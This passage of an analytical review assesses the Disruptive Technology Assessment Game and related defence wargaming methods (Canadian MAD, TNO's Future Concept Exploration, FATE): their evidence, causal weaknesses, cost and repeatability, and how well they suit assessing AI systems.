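The group is very unlikely to have checked the game's judgements against later events. If NATO's cards described systems 10 to 15 years away, as Canada's did, the systems in the 2006 pilot would have been due in 2016 at the earliest, four years after SAS-082 reported. Adlakha-Hutcheon, writing 12 years after the first Canadian games, lists five outputs of the Canadian version but doesn't mention any comparison of an old shortlist with what happened afterwards. Such a comparison may exist in classified or archived work.

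Such a check would be difficult. Engineers could establish whether the system on a card had become feasible in time, but there may be no evidence of whether it would have changed a commander's plan, because a force may never buy the system or meet the situation in the vignette. Officers could be right that a sedation weapon would transform a hostage rescue even if nobody ever builds one. The Ottawa cards of 2010 would make a reasonable test set, since more than half of their 2020 to 2030 period has passed, but the test would also need scores from Part II.

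NATO Allied Command Transformation classes the DTAG as a discovery experiment. For testing hypotheses, it suggests computer simulation, which can produce enough data for an adequate sample. By that classification, a game succeeds if it turns up an idea worth pursuing, and the entries on its shortlist are suggestions for further study.

### The claimed benefits

The game's supporters say it brings scientists and officers together early and gives decision-makers evidence for investment. The first claim has better support, and that benefit doesn't depend on any forecast being right. Many of the participants in Ottawa had never met before. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues report that participants liked the small mixed teams, that play went more smoothly on the second day, and that quieter people seemed to speak up more by then, although a few people dominated some discussions.

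Some evidence also suggests that people outside defence found the method useful. In 2012 and 2013, a Canadian working group on protecting telecommunications from cyberattack played a version with civilian computer security staff from government and industry. According to Adlakha-Hutcheon, the telecommunications companies later reported using the method to develop their own technical capabilities. Repeat use is better evidence than praise at the end of a session, but the companies could have valued the discussions even if the game's judgements were inaccurate.

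The claim about investment has weaker support. Adlakha-Hutcheon writes that evidence from the DTAG and MAD has supported investment decisions, citing a 2013 chapter by J. N. Bexfield on operations assessment. She adds that scientific organisations have developed capabilities after MAD indicated they would be useful. She names no programme or decision in either case, and she has a stake in the method because she helped develop it.

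Some of the Ottawa participants also had doubts. One question on the feedback form was whether the game had enabled the development of systems using potentially disruptive technologies. The answer was yes on nine of the 26 forms, maybe on six and no on seven, and it was blank on four. At least two people filled in a separate form for each of the two days, so fewer than 26 people responded. Most of the doubters wanted more time to refine the cards. Others doubted that the systems would influence investment unless managers had watched the game, which is a serious problem for a method meant to inform people who weren't there.

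### Does the card cause the change?

When analysts compare plans, they treat a fundamental change as the sign of a disruptive card. But teams enter the second round knowing the opponent's intentions from the first confrontation, and NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) tells them to pick the cards that "fundamentally change the approach". Either the knowledge or the instruction could produce some of the change by itself. This weakness follows from the published rules, though neither ACT nor the Canadian scientists raise it as an objection.

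Suppose Blue learns in the first confrontation of the hostage vignette that Red will avoid the main road. A Blue team with no cards might drop its roadblock and plan an ambush elsewhere. If a team with the sedation card uses it in that ambush, the card may get credit for a change that Red's route had already made necessary.

ACT's procedure offers a partial answer, because analysts follow the discussions to find out why each plan changed. If a Blue officer says that troops can go in only when the captors are asleep, analysts can use the record to link the new plan to the card. The record is less helpful when several cards arrive together, or when the reason a team gives afterwards is not why it made the choice. Players who have just been told to find cards that change their plan also have a reason to credit the cards.

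A proper control would need another pair of teams to plan the same operation twice. They would see the opponent's first plan and receive the same encouragement to rethink, but get no future systems. The changes between each team's first and second plans would show how much comes from practice, the encouragement to rethink and knowledge of the enemy. Organisers could give these teams cards describing equipment already in service, so that they had as much to read and choose from as the teams given future systems.

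One such comparison wouldn't settle much because teams differ, and running several would be hard when a single Canadian Part II already takes 12 to 16 players two or three days. An easier check would be a short third round in which the organisers take one card away. If Blue keeps much the same plan without the sedation card, the card wasn't responsible for the change. This wouldn't remove the effect of practice, but it would separate the effect of one card from that of the others.

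### Cost, competition and repeatability

The cost of a game limits how often anyone can repeat it. ACT considers the DTAG too expensive to organise lightly. Adlakha-Hutcheon is more optimistic about MAD, which she says needs about 20 participants in each part, a few specialists and a very small travel budget. The two views are compatible if her estimate leaves out the officers' and scientists' working time. She also acknowledges that a good design requires careful preparation and a good understanding of the client's problem.

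Competition caused trouble in Ottawa, where teams tried to win instead of improving the cards. Besides the joint session for repairing cards, Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues proposed narrower vignettes and five-minute pauses to prepare each response. Some players objected that directed confrontations would be too confining, since real opponents also sidestep each other. Both sides have a point, because a Red team that ignores a card does little to improve it in Part I but may reveal in Part II that the card doesn't matter.

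A different military adviser or scenario could also easily have produced a different set of promising technologies. Before the road-building vignette, the adviser to one team of scientists told them the problem was defending finished sections of road, not the crews building them. That advice shaped the team's cards before Red had made a move. Another participant complained that the scenario left little room for cultural, social or psychological ways of reducing a conflict.

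Switzerland's DEFTECH programme, which studies future technologies for the country's armed forces, made similar criticisms based on its work between 2017 and 2020. It found the results hard to replicate and the imagined systems too general. For example, teams given a card for "autonomous drones" must each imagine the drones' range, numbers and reliability, so two teams may be judging different systems under the same name. More detailed cards would help but would take longer to write.

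NATO's SAS-139 group has since worked on analytical wargaming, particularly how to capture, analyse and use data from games. The DTAG captures data fairly well, with analysts following each team's discussions. Its analysis is looser, because the Canadian formula has no scale and the published accounts don't report how often two analysts agree that a plan has changed fundamentally. Having two people score the plans separately would be an easy improvement. They still couldn't tell whether a plan would work, because the game relies on players' arguments and has no detailed rules for calculating an outcome. Gazzaneo and colleagues combined wargaming with simulation in their harbour protection study, mainly because wargame outcomes are largely qualitative.

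### Games that changed the method

NATO's SAS-123 group addressed the narrowness of a single scenario with Futures Assessed alongside socio-Technical Evolutions (FATE), which considers social factors together with technology across alternative futures. For example, a surveillance system might transform an operation in a future where the public accepts constant monitoring, but be unusable in one where courts or voters reject it. Players in a standard DTAG set only in the first future would rate the system highly, and the results would not show that the rating depended on public consent. Adding futures requires more preparation and more play.

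TNO changed the game in a different way. In *Future Game Concept Exploration*, Lefferts and van der Hulst describe three faults in TNO's earlier sessions on future military capabilities. Players struggled to stop thinking about the present. Too few civilian experts took part for the mixed teams to work well. The sessions also had no true adversary. Instead, a "challenge board" invented events to test the players' solutions, but play moved too fast for it to respond properly.

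TNO's new format, the Future Concept Exploration game, has players invent the concepts, much as in Part I of MAD. Lefferts and van der Hulst tested a version about how the Dutch armed forces might use games, for example to recruit cyber specialists. Each team combined military knowledge with technical or gaming expertise and played a contractor competing for defence funding. A team had ten coins, and each concept cost one to three, which discouraged extravagant ideas. In each round, the game master introduced a prepared challenge ten minutes after the teams started developing their ideas. In a round on deterrence, the teams had to adapt their concepts to an enemy that was no longer a state.

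In the main test, eight players in three teams produced 15 concepts over five rounds. The players praised the mixed teams and said competition helped them work together. The challenges forced a serious rethink in only two rounds. Players found the videos of future scenarios too close to the present, partly because TNO had reused them from an earlier workshop.

Two gaming experts rated the concepts from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.95 for technological feasibility, 3.70 for novelty and 3.35 for the likelihood of achieving the desired psychological effect. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The more novel concepts tended to score lower on psychological effect. The test had no comparison group using the old format, so it can't show that the new one produces better ideas. It does show that measuring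 agreement between raters is practical in a small game.

The new format also lacks the DTAG's comparison, because the teams never plan an operation both with and without their inventions. It is better suited to producing cards than to judging which of them would disrupt a force.

### Does the method suit AI?

A DTAG card describes what a system does, and players generally plan as though it will work. This assumption is a bigger simplification for AI than for a faster boat, because an AI system may perform well in testing and then fail on unfamiliar data, or an enemy may learn to feed it misleading inputs. Canadian specialists check the cards for plausibility before Part II, but a plausible system can still be wrong often enough to ruin a plan.

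TNO's DTAG-style cards had room for assumptions and critical performance, and an error rate would fit there. Organisers could also let a referee announce a failure during the second round. If Blue's plan relies on drones that recognise hostile boats, the referee could say that they have mistaken a fishing boat for a hostile one and ask Blue to continue. Blue's commander would then have to decide whether to keep using the drones knowing that they make mistakes, which is more informative than a decision that assumes they never do.

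A second difficulty is that organisers choose the cards before play according to what they consider feasible within the game's period, so a mistaken view of AI can keep an important system out of the game. In TNO's exploration game, for example, players thinking about 2030 expected much better AI and proposed a digital psychologist that would diagnose and treat soldiers and refer those at risk of suicide to a human psychiatrist. Other teams wanted AI to replace human opponents, teammates and instructors in training.

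Lefferts and van der Hulst rated the psychologist's feasibility as moderate to low. In 2017 they described progress in language processing as steady but slow, and they were unimpressed by some 40 years of work on automated tutors. Chatbots could hold fluent conversations on almost any subject well before 2030, so the players' optimism about language was closer to the truth. The doubts about treatment may prove sounder, because a chatbot can converse fluently without providing safe therapy. If the same experts had selected the cards for a DTAG, though, officers might never have had the chance to plan with an AI that could talk.

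The usual horizon of 10 to 15 years is also a poor fit for AI, which may need one closer to the three years that Adlakha-Hutcheon calls the far future for cyber operations. According to the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* on AI, the technology should shorten innovation cycles by improving analysis.

Slow publication adds to the problem. Canada's report on the October 2010 game is dated December 2012. A report on AI that took as long could describe technology as futuristic when armed forces were already buying it.

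Rapid change also makes the baseline less reliable. Officers are supposed to make their first plan with current technology, but they may not know what current AI can do. A card could then change their plan by telling them about something that already exists. That would be useful to learn, but it would show a gap in the officers' knowledge rather than the effect of a future technology. Briefing them on current systems before the first round would reduce the problem.

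Organisers could respond to the pace of AI by shortening the game's horizon and playing it more often. The Canadian practice of keeping cards for later sessions would help, because a team could replay an old vignette with updated descriptions and see whether its plan changed again. Frequent play is much more realistic at the lower cost Adlakha-Hutcheon describes than at the higher one ACT warns about.
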